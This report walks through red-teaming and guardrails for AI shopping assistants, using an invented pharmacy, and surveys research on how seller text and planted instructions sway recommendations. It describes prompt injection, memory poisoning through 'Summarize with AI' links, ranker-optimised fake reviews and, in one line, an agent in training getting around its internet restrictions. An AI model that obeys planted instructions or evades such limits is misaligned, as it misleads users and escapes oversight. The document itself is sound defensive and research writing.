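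People from affected groups can find a failure with very little technical knowledge. At a public event in 2023, a community college student from a small town in India asked a model about the town and got an answer that could have described anywhere. The pharmacy might invite a customer who fasts during Ramadan to test its assistant. She would think to ask how to take a medicine labeled "three times a day with food", while the label would seem clear to a tester who doesn't fast. The assistant might tell her to take all three doses between sunset and bedtime, too close together to be safe.

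Singh and colleagues object that developers usually invite the public to take part only after a system has been built. They call this an imbalance of power, because people can evaluate the finished system but can't help shape it during development. If the pharmacy had asked the customer who fasts while it was writing its six requirements, she could have suggested a seventh. If it asks her a week before release, she can report the bad advice about doses, but it is rather late to ask whether an app should give such advice at all.

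#### Keeping the testers separate

The people who build a guardrail are badly placed to test it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the approach of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They want the red team to be separate from the people who develop mitigations, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. The testers could be other experts inside the company or partners outside it.

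The pharmacy's engineers believed that anything in stock was safe to sell, so they would have tested whether the assistant recommended out-of-stock items. It would have passed, and their assumption would have gone untested. Shah and colleagues were writing about people who deliberately misuse AI to cause severe harm, and they left accidental mistakes out of their paper. Their argument also applies to accidents, because it concerns the builders' assumptions rather than the user's intent.

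Separate testers can still know a lot about the product. Shah and colleagues suggest giving the red team full knowledge of the mitigations, or weakening the mitigations during the test, to make up for the extra effort a real attacker might put in. Singh's interviewees said that testers who know too little about a system can't work out where to look, while those who know it too well grow complacent and look for familiar failures.

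Developers often pay outside testers, which creates a conflict of interest. One practitioner proposed that governments and foundations share the cost. Developers also make testers sign confidentiality agreements, which are meant to let companies share unfinished products safely. Some testers told Singh and colleagues that they had chosen not to report a safety issue to the company that hired them, because they might want to discuss it publicly later and feared that doing so would break the agreement.

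Many companies have no red team. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) notes that small firms, individual developers and experts in particular fields increasingly have to test their own systems without the resources of a large organisation. A small pharmacy chain could still ask its branch staff to spend a few afternoons testing what its engineers built.

### What the testers are told to look for

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists three main design decisions, which are who is on the team, how much access testers get and what guidance they receive. The guidance can determine what a good team finds. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, nobody had told its expert testers to look for sycophancy.

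*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the instructions matter. It reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others defined a long list of harms.

The researchers then ran an experiment with language models in place of people. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the next named loss of life, and the most specific also named a particular means of causing it. One model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tried each attack on five other models or versions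 of models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Another model judged the answers, of which 20,812 were usable.

The broadest instructions led to a harmful answer in 18.3% of attempts, the middle level in 16.1% and the most specific in 17.3%. These average differences are small, but some individual differences were larger. Against the most heavily guarded of the five models, the success rate for physical harm was 13.9% with broad instructions and 5.3% with the most specific. Feffer and colleagues think models are more likely to refuse a request that names a grave harm outright than a vaguer one. Instructions that included examples succeeded more often than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), but only certain sets of instructions had examples, and something else in those sets could explain part of the difference.

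Changing the kind of harm named in the red team's instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, while changing the model under attack shifted them by a factor of about 1.31. So if a red team reports few physical harms, its instructions could explain that nearly as much as the product does.

No people took part in the experiment, and human testers may interpret instructions more freely than a model does. A success rate also doesn't measure how many different problems the attacks revealed. Still, the results give the pharmacy some reason to first ask its testers for any way a customer could be hurt, with the story of the paracetamol sachets attached as an example, and only then give them a list of forbidden categories.

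### Manual and automated testing

An automated red team is a program that writes prompts, sends them to a product, scores the answers and often uses the scores to write better prompts. Microsoft's team built PyRIT, one of the best-known tools for this, because it had too many products to test by hand. Automation also lets testers repeat a prompt many times. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers can't tell from a single bad answer whether the failure happens half the time or once in a thousand tries.

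*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports a test of Meta's Llama Scout model in which an automated system made 7,727 attempts in about three hours, with a success rate of around 85%, according to the system's builders. The attempts covered 68 goals, and the builders say that operators should be free to focus on what to probe. A person therefore still has to think of the harm, which is usually the hard part of finding a missing guardrail.

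#### Which finds more

The most direct comparison of automated and manual approaches is *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), which analysed users' attempts to solve set challenges on a platform called Crucible. Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%. Users who relied on automation alone succeeded in 76.9% of cases, compared with 63.1% for those who mixed automated and manual sessions.

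These figures don't prove that automation caused the difference. Users chose their own methods, and the 3–5% who automated anything probably knew more about attacking AI systems than the rest. The mixed approach may have done worse because people switched methods when a challenge proved difficult. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that human attackers in open competitions range from experts to beginners, so an average is a poor guide to what a skilled person can do. It also notes that an automated attempt costs far less than a human one.

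The comparison has a more basic limitation as evidence about finding guardrail gaps. Each challenge on the platform had a goal set in advance, so the comparison shows whether people or automated systems reach a known target more often. No 2026 study seems to have given both the same product and compared the kinds of gap they find.

#### What each is good at

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends using a program to generate attacks at scale and human experts to look for those it misses, particularly attacks that take several steps or depend on context. The pharmacy's parcel fits this advice, because a program that read thousands of the assistant's answers would have found nothing wrong with the one about the saltwater spray.

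But people also miss things that a program can find. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes an automated red team for chatbots that offer therapy. When mental health professionals examined the results, they were struck by Character.AI, which patients rated highly but which also had many adverse outcomes. One clinician recognised the pattern from the start of her career, when her clients had liked her but made little progress. The participants said that such risks, which develop over time, were difficult to capture with any other method.

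The pharmacy's codeine problem develops in the same way. A human tester would need months to discover that the assistant keeps recommending the tablets, whereas a program could simulate six months of shopping in an afternoon. A person would still have to read the record and realise that a customer who buys codeine every week is in trouble. In the therapy study, too, clinicians explained the pattern that the program produced.

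#### Scoring the answers

Automated testing produces more answers than people can read, so most teams have a program score them, which is less reliable than it looks. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) tested eight automated evaluators from published papers on the same 2,080 answers, which came from two attacks on two language models. The evaluators produced different attack success rates, partly because they used different criteria for harm. In one comparison, two evaluators gave opposite results for which model was more vulnerable, while human labels on some of the answers showed little difference between the models.

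A company that chose its model by one such score could have picked either model, depending on which evaluator it used. Bullwinkel and colleagues find automated scoring good enough for simple checks, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. So at the pharmacy, a pharmacist has to read at least a sample of the answers.

Most of the practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* also considered human judgement more trustworthy, and eight of them used some form of it to check their results. But they chose students, collaborators or paid online workers based on convenience, and the field has no standard for choosing labelers, even though human labels are more reliable only if the labelers know the subject.

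Reading the answers can also be unpleasant. Feffer and colleagues used models for both the attacks and the scoring, but they still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed a selection of the results. Microsoft's team says testers need to be able to stop when they have had enough and should have mental health support.

#### Practice in 2026

The large AI companies now combine the methods. In July 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT‑Red* (2026) that it had trained a model to attack its other models, because its existing approaches did not scale and its latest models had saturated common robustness tests. For GPT-6 Astra, it used internal and external testers and new rounds of automated attacks. In a separate post on preparing Astra for release, OpenAI says that jailbreaks found through automated red teaming had already helped it improve the safeguards around an earlier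 model, GPT-5.6.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of the model's hacking abilities by both the company and the UK government's AI Security Institute. An earlier Anthropic system card from the same year has sections on long conversations, self-harm, eating disorders and political bias, so the company also tests for failures that can happen without an attacker.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes the best current practice as a mix of manual and automated attacks, and adds that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. The pharmacy chain benefits from the laboratories' work whenever it builds on one of their models. But none of the laboratories has seen its ordering program, so only the chain can find out what the program sends customers.

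## When recommendations can be manipulated

The ordering program sent that customer decongestant tablets by accident, because they were the closest match. But sellers earn money when an assistant recommends their products, so some will deliberately try to influence its recommendations, and none of the invented pharmacy's six requirements deals with this.

A team can look for this kind of gap by asking who gains if a recommendation changes and what they could alter to change it. Whoever the team identifies, often a respectable company, can serve as the misuser in a misuse case and as the actor a red team imitates.

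### Who gains, and what they can touch

Suppose the pharmacy's app also lists goods from outside companies, which write their own product descriptions. One company sells vitamin D tablets and gains whenever the assistant recommends them over another company's identical tablets. It has no access to the language model or to its rivals' listings, but it can still influence the assistant in several ways.

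| Channel | Who controls it | What the vitamin company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Customers, real and fake | Pay people to leave five stars |
| Product text | The seller | Call the tablets a best-seller |
| List position | The pharmacy chain | Pay for the top place |
| Retrieved pages | Whoever publishes them | Publish a comparison of vitamins that its own brand wins |
| Saved memory | The customer, and anyone whose text the assistant stores | Get the assistant to save a preference for its brand |

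Sellers were manipulating ratings long before language models. Many older recommender systems used *collaborative filtering*, which predicts what a customer will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Attackers created fake accounts and used them to rate popular items much as real customers did, so the system would match the accounts with real customers. They then gave top ratings to the product they wanted to sell.

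An assistant that reads only a product's average rating is easier to manipulate, because fake accounts don't need believable tastes. If a brand of vitamin D tablets has 100 ratings that average 4.4, 20 fake five-star ratings raise the average to 4.5.

### What moves a shopping agent

Raising a product's rating by just 0.1 can change what an AI agent buys. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. An agent looks at the page and buys one, knowing only that it should suit a typical person. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random, so product quality can't explain a tag's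 effect.

The study analysed the agent's choices with a conditional logit model, which gives each product *j* a score *U*(*j*). The probability that the agent picks *j* is exp(*U*(*j*)) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products, so adding *b* to a product's score multiplies its odds by exp(*b*). For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds by 2.89. If a product has a 10% chance of being picked, the tag raises its odds from 1 to 9 to 2.89 to 9, or a 24.3% chance.

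| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

With GPT-4.1, 20 fake ratings might double the vitamin company's sales. The researchers estimate that a seller could instead use the extra 0.1 to raise its price by about two thirds without losing any share. The figure was about a third with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a quarter with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

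All three models favoured the top row but preferred different columns. GPT-4.1 leaned towards the far left, Claude Sonnet 4 towards the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the right. If Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would pick the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Model updates can also change these preferences. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the favoured row switched from the bottom to the top. A similar update by the pharmacy could move sales from one company to another without anybody editing a listing.

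Allouah and colleagues also tested product text. They gave a second language model the page and each product's sales share, and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but a phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini. Each product got only one rewrite, so the averages probably understate what a seller could achieve by trying dozens and keeping the best.

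Assistants that search the web may also favour a page because of who published it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of texts with the same meaning but different source names. Several models had strong preferences, some of them sensible: models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% for papers on computer vision. The models also tended to treat a web address like the source it resembled, which Khan and colleagues warn could help impostors. The vitamin company could legally exploit the preference for certain sources by paying for an article on a reputable health site.

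### What a sentence is worth

These experiments mostly measure how often an agent picks a product. When an agent picks two products nearly every time, that measure can't show which has the stronger influence. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoid this problem by measuring influence in money.

A *seller cue* is wording a seller controls that may sway a recommendation, such as a best-seller claim. Its *price-equivalent* is the smallest price premium at which a model picks the product with the cue over a matched product without it in at most half of trials.

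#### The procedure

The researchers start with two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. They add one sentence to one product's description and ask a model which product it would recommend. Then they raise that product's price to 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26% above the other's, asking again each time.

A model might recommend a product because it comes first, or for some other reason unrelated to the cue. The researchers therefore *counterbalance* the trials. Each product carries the cue half the time, and the product with the cue comes first half the time. They run each of the four resulting arrangements six times, for 24 trials per pair at each price. With six pairs and eight prices, including the equal price, one cue normally takes 6 × 8 × 24 = 1,152 trials. The main audit covered seven models and two kinds of product, headphones and coffee machines,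 in 113,472 trials.

The share seldom lands on exactly one half at one of the eight prices, so the researchers draw a straight line between the two nearest points. Suppose the pharmacy runs the audit on its vitamin D tablets, with these invented results. At an 8% premium the assistant picks the tablets with the best-seller claim in 62% of trials, and at 12% it picks them in 44%. The line between these points crosses one half at

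8 + 4 × (0.62 − 0.50) / (0.62 − 0.44) ≈ 10.7%.

If the rival tablets cost £8.00, the company could charge about £8.85 and still get half the recommendations. A customer who followed a recommendation for its tablets would pay about 85p more because of a sentence she may never have read.

#### The results

The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o on headphones.

| What the added sentence claims | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
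|---|---|---|
| Top best-seller, with over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% |
| Audio experts recommend it | 100% | 19.8% |
| Best-seller, with over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Each unit has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% |
| Only a few are left | 95% | 1.6% |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (the rival's listing gives the same fact as one in ten returning it) | 72% | 22.3% |

In six of the cue conditions, GPT-4o chose the product with the cue in at least 95% of trials at equal price, but the cues' price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. In a test that only counted choices, the serial number would appear about as influential as the best-seller claim. GPT-4o seems to use the serial number as a tie-breaker and ignores it once the product costs slightly more. Counting choices can even rank cues in the wrong order. GPT-4o chose the product with the cue more often when the cue said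 that few were left than when it said that nine in ten buyers keep the product, but the price-equivalent of the claim about buyers was about fourteen times as large.

The same claim of 10,000 customers had very different effects on other models, with a price-equivalent of 13.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet avoided products with few left, choosing them in only 19% of trials when prices were equal.

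A model can have a low price-equivalent for a cue that strongly affects its choices, because the figure also depends on how strongly the model reacts to price. Claude Sonnet chose the expert-recommended headphones in 75% of trials at equal price, but small price increases made it less likely to choose them. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-seller even at more than double the price, but it barely reacted to price. When neither of two identical products had a cue, it still picked the one priced 10% higher 44% of the time. The pharmacy would therefore need to test the model it uses and include a trial without any cue.

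Buecheler and colleagues advise trusting the rankings and rough sizes more than the exact percentages. The 12.9% figure pools results for six pairs of headphones, which ranged from 10% to more than 26%, and rewording the question shifted the effects of the strongest cues by up to about eight points. A forced choice between two products also leaves out everything else in a live shop, and most of the models were older or smaller than the flagship models of late 2026. Still, a rough figure would let the pharmacy judge whether a sentence costs its customers pennies or pounds.

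It would tell the vitamin company the same thing. In a separate test on five pairs of headphones, the researchers measured the effects of nine cues and kept the best one for each pair. When they measured again, the chosen cues had an effect 13.3 percentage points larger than the average of the nine.

### Is a true best-seller claim manipulation?

A seller's text can change an assistant's recommendation by giving relevant information about the product, by persuading through praise or the way it presents a fact, or by hiding an instruction to the model, like the prompt injection in the scammer's email. A team has to distinguish between these because a guardrail that blocks instructions may not keep praise from influencing the recommendation.

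GPT-4o paid 22.3% more for a product whose listing said that nine in ten buyers keep it, even though the rival's listing stated the same fact as a return rate of one in ten. This is the clearest case of persuasion in the audit, because the difference in wording gave no reason to pay more. Not every change of wording had an effect. Writing 25% as "one in four" made no difference to the model's choices.

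The best-seller claim is harder to judge. The audit treats it as true, and popularity can be a sensible reason to choose a product. But both listings showed the same rating from the same number of customers. The rival may have sold just as well without mentioning it, and the model had no way to check.

The pharmacy can find out, because it has the sales figures for both brands of vitamin D. It could add them to both listings and run the audit again. If the premium fell from 10.7% to 1%, most of the popularity sentence's effect would have come from the rival listing not mentioning its sales. Whether to call that manipulation is partly a matter of taste, but the pharmacy doesn't need to decide. It can let the assistant mention popularity only when the chain's own sales figures support it.

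#### When the assistant picks the worse product

When products are matched, an agent's choice is clearly wrong only if it paid more. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project separate from RiskLens, therefore gave models choices with a right answer. In the shopping test, one product met every requirement in the customer's request and each of the others missed one. The researchers then added a made-up sales claim or a planted instruction to one of the worse products. The table shows how often each model still picked the right one.

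| Model | Without and with a sales claim | Without and with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% → 62.5% | 86.5% → 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% → 55.5% | 92.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% → 66.5% | 86.0% → 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% → 71.0% | 89.5% → 88.0% |

The sales claim misled all four models, while the instruction badly misled only Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose successor resisted it. So a model can get better at resisting hidden instructions without getting better at resisting persuasion. Small differences in the table mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy varied from 72% to 94% across the shopping tests even before any manipulation.

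Manipulation worked best when the options were closely matched. In a similar test on hiring, a planted instruction cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.0% to 61.5% when the other candidates lacked one of three qualifications. The instruction had no effect when they lacked two. The pharmacy sells many vitamins that are nearly equivalent, so it can't rely much on the second result.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that praise with no checkable content can sway which software tool a small OpenAI model chooses. Each trial gave a model two tool descriptions, one of which might include such praise. Four kinds of praise together raised the rate at which a tool was chosen by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4 nano and 43 for GPT-5.4 mini. Adding a real specification had about as much effect as adding a single superlative.

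Praise never led either model to pick a tool that didn't cover the right region or language. But Nano picked tools whose limit was too low for the job in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. The worst results came from file storage, where the request and the two limits mixed megabytes and gigabytes. Wang fixed the main hypotheses in advance but identified this pattern afterwards, from only four applications. The results are also provisional until independent raters confirm that the praise contains no factual claims.

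Vitamin D has the same problem with units. A customer's doctor tells her to take 25 micrograms a day, and she asks the assistant for tablets of that strength. The invented company's listing contains only true statements, but it praises the tablets warmly and gives their strength as 400 IU (international units), which is 10 micrograms. A rival's plainly written listing gives the strength as 25 micrograms. If the assistant behaves like nano, it may recommend the praised tablets, and she'll take less than half of what her doctor advised.

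#### Text written for the ranker

Some text falls between persuasion and instruction. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a listing for a car-engine hose that included a fluent first-person account of testing it against competitors and finding them worse. An optimisation program had written the account to get a high ranking from a language model that ranks products, and the hose rose from tenth place to first.

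The account contained no instructions to the model, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss it. A customer could read it without noticing anything odd. But nobody had tested the hoses, so the account was false information presented as a persuasive review. For borderline text, the team can ask whether the seller would mind the customer reading it. If so, the text is probably an instruction. If not, the team still has to ask whether it is true and whether it should change the recommendation.

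### Instructions that stay in memory

A manipulated listing affects one recommendation at a time, but a seller who manages to write to an assistant's memory once can affect every later conversation. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to do this through links labelled "Summarize with AI".

A company places a link on its website or in an email. When a reader clicks it, her AI assistant opens with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary of the page, which she wanted, and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant has a memory and follows the instruction, it saves it as though she had given it. When she asks for advice weeks later, the assistant favours the company because of an instruction she has never seen. In a demonstration with an invented website, Microsoft showed the site listed among an assistant's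 saved memories.

Over 60 days, its researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All 31 were real businesses, in industries including health and finance. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools that add the links to a website, so a marketing department could set one up without hiring anyone who understands AI.

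The figures count attempts and don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved anything, or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. The figures may also undercount attempts, because a search of emails would miss links that appear only on websites. The finding is still good evidence that ordinary companies have a motive and a method for trying to manipulate recommendations, which a product team needs to know when it asks who gains.

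The pharmacy's marketing team has made the same thing possible by having engineers build newsletter links that open the assistant with a question already typed, such as one about hay fever. The links work from any website. The vitamin company now publishes an article on tiredness, with a button that opens the pharmacy's assistant with a question about vitamin D. The prompt also contains a hidden instruction to save a preference for the company's brand.

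A customer clicks the button in March and gets a helpful answer. In October she asks for a multivitamin, and the assistant recommends the company's £14 product "because you prefer this brand". She doesn't remember saying so, but she has told the assistant about her health many times and assumes she must have. As with the codeine tablets, testing one conversation at a time would not reveal the problem.

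### Guardrails against planted instructions

The most direct guardrail keeps content separate from instructions. The system marks product descriptions, web pages and text from links as material to read, and developers train or instruct the model not to obey anything in them. Microsoft lists content separation among its safeguards but gives no figures for how well it works. The work falls mainly on developers, who must track where each piece of text came from. The pharmacy's engineers had not done this, so the assistant received the vitamin company's prompt as if the customer had typed it.

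Even perfect separation would leave the best-seller claim alone. That claim is content, and the assistant is supposed to read content.

The pharmacy could ask customers to confirm each item before the assistant saves it to memory. Microsoft lets users of its Copilot assistant view and delete saved memories, but this protects them less because they have to suspect a problem first. Microsoft reports no test of that control. A confirmation takes one tap, but people who see many confirmations stop reading them. The pharmacy should probably ask only when an item would affect later recommendations, and show where the item came from. Most people would correctly answer a question like "Save a preference for this brand, requested by a link on another website?"

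A simpler rule would be to never let text from a link write to memory. The newsletter doesn't need that ability, so the pharmacy would lose nothing. A confirmation would still be useful for anything that reaches memory by another route, such as a product page.

### Guardrails against persuasion

Telling the model to be careful is the easiest guardrail to add, but it has worked only in some tests. Tang and colleagues added a warning to GPT-4o's instructions that named possible biases and told it to put quality first. With the warning, a sales claim lowered accuracy in the shopping test by 8.5 percentage points instead of 19.5, and a planted instruction lowered it by 1.5 points instead of 12.5. But when Wang warned five models that some tools came from commercial partners, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became noticeably less likely to pick the heavily advertised one. Allouah and colleagues found that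 telling a model to ignore list position barely helped, and Khan and colleagues had little success telling models to ignore sources.

The warnings may have worked better for GPT-4o because there was a right answer. When two products are almost equal, advice to choose on quality gives the model little basis for choosing. The pharmacy should include a warning, since adding one takes almost no effort, but it should test the warning on its own model and not rely on it.

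Better evidence supports removing the sales text, at least for small models. Wang replaced prose descriptions with *structured fields*, which list each limit separately. When the weaker tool's description included praise and the deciding limit was a number, nano picked the right tool in 49% of trials with prose and 88% with fields and no sales text. For mini, the fields alone made no clear difference, but removing the sales text raised correct choices by 13 points.

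Rearranging the text without removing its claims could even make them more influential. Buecheler and colleagues tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and its probability instead of writing an answer. When they gave Jev the product details as structured data, the effect of the 10,000-customer claim rose from the equivalent of a 2.0% price difference to that of a 10.8% difference.

For the pharmacy, this means showing the assistant each vitamin's strength in micrograms, pack size, ingredients and price, and leaving the advertising on the product page for customers. Someone has to fill in those fields for every item and check them, because a seller can enter false figures there too. Wang did not test any way of checking them. Some useful details, such as the taste of a children's syrup, may not fit in any field.

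#### Detecting persuasive listings

The chain could also look for overly persuasive listings. Yu and colleagues have a language model score each listing on five persuasive techniques, such as citing authority, criticizing competitors or telling a story that ends in a verdict. If a listing uses any of them forcefully, their system moves it to the bottom of the results. Two smaller checks look for garbled text and listings stuffed with search terms.

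The detector caught 89.6% of attacks that used a reasoned argument and 96.2% of those that used fake reviews. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed a product into the top three, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest listings. Paraphrasing or shortening every listing blocked a similar share of attacks but pushed at least 4% of honest listings out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for the detector.

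Even with a low error rate, most of the detector's flags can be false alarms. If the pharmacy lists 5,000 products and sellers have manipulated 20 of them, the detector would correctly flag about 19 of those and wrongly flag about 60 others. A person should therefore check each flagged listing before the app demotes it. The detector also did worse on web pages, where it caught only half of the reasoned arguments. The attackers didn't know about the detector, and a determined seller who did would soon learn to argue more subtly.

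It wouldn't settle the best-seller claim either. The scoring instructions give low marks to ordinary factual statements, so one true sentence about 10,000 customers might well pass. This protects honest sellers, but it also lets through a cue worth 12.9% to GPT-4o.

### Order and sponsorship

The chain itself controls the order of the list. With identical descriptions, nano and mini each picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second. Using two identical products without cues, Buecheler and colleagues found that first place was worth 1.0% in price for GPT-4o and 14.0% for GPT-4o mini.

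If the app shuffles near-equal products for each customer, the vitamin company can't gain a permanent advantage by reaching the top of the list. Shuffling is easy to add and fairer to sellers, but it doesn't improve any single recommendation, which still depends partly on luck. The app also shouldn't shuffle products when some are clearly better matches for the customer.

To help the customer as well, the pharmacy could ask the model twice, with the order reversed, and recommend a product only if the model picks it both times. When the answers differ, the app could show both products and let her choose. Making two calls one after the other may take longer than the three seconds the fifth requirement allows. Running them at the same time would be faster, but the pharmacy would still pay for both.

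Labelling sponsored products helps customers understand what they see, but its effect on models varies. In the exploratory part of Wang's work, a "Sponsored" label cut the share choosing the heavily advertised tool by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models, but changed it by only 3 points in DeepSeek-V3. In the mock shop, the same label lowered a product's 10% chance by no more than about two points. Labels also work only when someone discloses the payment. Because sellers lose some recommendations by disclosing payment and gain them by buying fake ratings, the chain would have to enforce disclosure as well as ask for it.

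The chain may not want to do that, because it also stands to gain. Its commercial department could sell the top place in the list, or a "Pharmacist's choice" badge like the "Overall Pick" tag that more than quadrupled a product's chances of being chosen by Gemini 2.5 Flash. A badge that a pharmacist awards for clinical reasons gives customers useful information, but if the vitamin company can buy it, the assistant will pass on an advertisement as professional advice. Somebody outside the commercial department should therefore decide which products get the badge.

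## How findings become guardrails, and why some do not

By now the invented pharmacy chain knows of about a dozen ways its assistant could hurt somebody, but its customers are no safer until somebody changes the product. One of those gaps, the recalled cough syrup that a branch manager raised at the premortem, takes more work to close than it took to find.

### From a remark to a requirement

The only record of the manager's remark is a note, "recalled cough syrup". An engineer who finds it three weeks later can't tell what to fix, so a tester writes a description that lets anyone on the team reproduce the problem. In a test copy of the app, she sets a syrup's stock count to 12 bottles. She announces a recall as head office would, by emailing the branches, and then asks the assistant for something for a chesty cough. The assistant recommends the recalled syrup in 14 of 20 attempts. She records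 the model version, her exact words, the stock count, the answers and what should have happened.

The team then judges how severe and how likely the harm is. A recall over a misprinted box may harm nobody, whereas a contaminated syrup could put a child in hospital. Nobody knows which kind the next recall will be, so the team assumes the worse one. For likelihood, it makes a rough estimate. The chain has six recalls a year, and the bottles stay in the back rooms for about five days. Customers ask the assistant for that type of product 40 times a day, it recommends the recalled one 70% of the time, and one customer in ten orders it:

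6 × 5 × 40 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 84 orders a year.

If staff notice the problem with three orders out of four, 21 customers a year still receive a recalled medicine. Most of the numbers behind this estimate are guesses, but even if the true figure is five times smaller, about four customers a year would receive a medicine that may be contaminated. That is too many, so the team can act without a better estimate. The team also avoids multiplying severity by likelihood to get a single score, because thousands of slow answers could then rank above one poisoned child.

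Finding an owner for the gap is harder. The assistant's engineers blame the stock data. The stock team says the count is right because the bottles are in the building, and the quality department says it emailed the branches. All three are correct, so a gap like this can go unfixed. The chain assigns the gap to the chief pharmacist, who can give instructions to all three departments and delay the release.

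An owner also needs to act in time. In September 2026, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI within 15 minutes when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

The chief pharmacist has several guardrails to choose from, each with its own weakness.

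| Guardrail | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Tell the model not to recommend recalled goods | It doesn't know which goods those are |
| Add the recall notices to its instructions | It may misread a notice |
| Remove recalled goods from the catalogue it searches | Somebody has to keep the recall list current |
| Block the sale at checkout | The assistant has already recommended the product |
| Have staff check each order as they pack it | A new employee may not have read the email |

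Whichever she chooses, the team needs a seventh requirement that, within 15 minutes of a recall, the assistant must stop recommending the product and the app must stop selling it. Without the time limit, a list that updates overnight would arguably meet the requirement.

Finally, the team writes an *acceptance test*, which a repair must pass. The test has 40 conversations in which the natural recommendation would be a recalled product, and 40 in which it would be a similar but safe product. The second set is necessary because an assistant that refused to recommend anything would get a perfect score on the first.

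### When a repair causes another failure

The engineers start with the quickest repair, adding the recall notices to the assistant's instructions. That repair doesn't pass, so they try removing recalled goods from the catalogue instead. These are the invented results.

| Version | Recalled product recommended | Safe product refused |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Recall notices in the instructions | 2 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
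| Recalled goods removed from the catalogue | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The first repair nearly solves the original problem but creates another. The notice covers one syrup, but the assistant becomes cautious about everything that manufacturer makes, including its paracetamol for children. A father whose daughter has a fever at midnight leaves without medicine for her. The STPA listed this hazard as H2, a person going without a medicine they urgently need.

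The second repair passes the acceptance test. A tester then tries a case missing from both sets of conversations, posing as a customer who bought the syrup last week and wants to know how much to take. The assistant no longer finds the syrup in the catalogue, so it relies on what the model learned about cough syrups in training and tells her to take 10 ml four times a day. The first version would probably have warned her, because it had the recall notice.

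For the third repair, the engineers put recalled goods back in the catalogue, marked as not for sale, with advice to stop taking them and return them to a branch. The team adds 20 conversations with customers who already own a recalled product, then runs all 100, not just the new ones, to check whether relisting the goods has brought back the original failure.

Once the assistant passes, the team reruns the 100 conversations as a regression test whenever the model or the stock system changes. The conversations test only the assistant, but a recall also depends on somebody updating the list. So once a month, head office recalls a dummy product in the live app and checks how long the assistant takes to stop recommending it.

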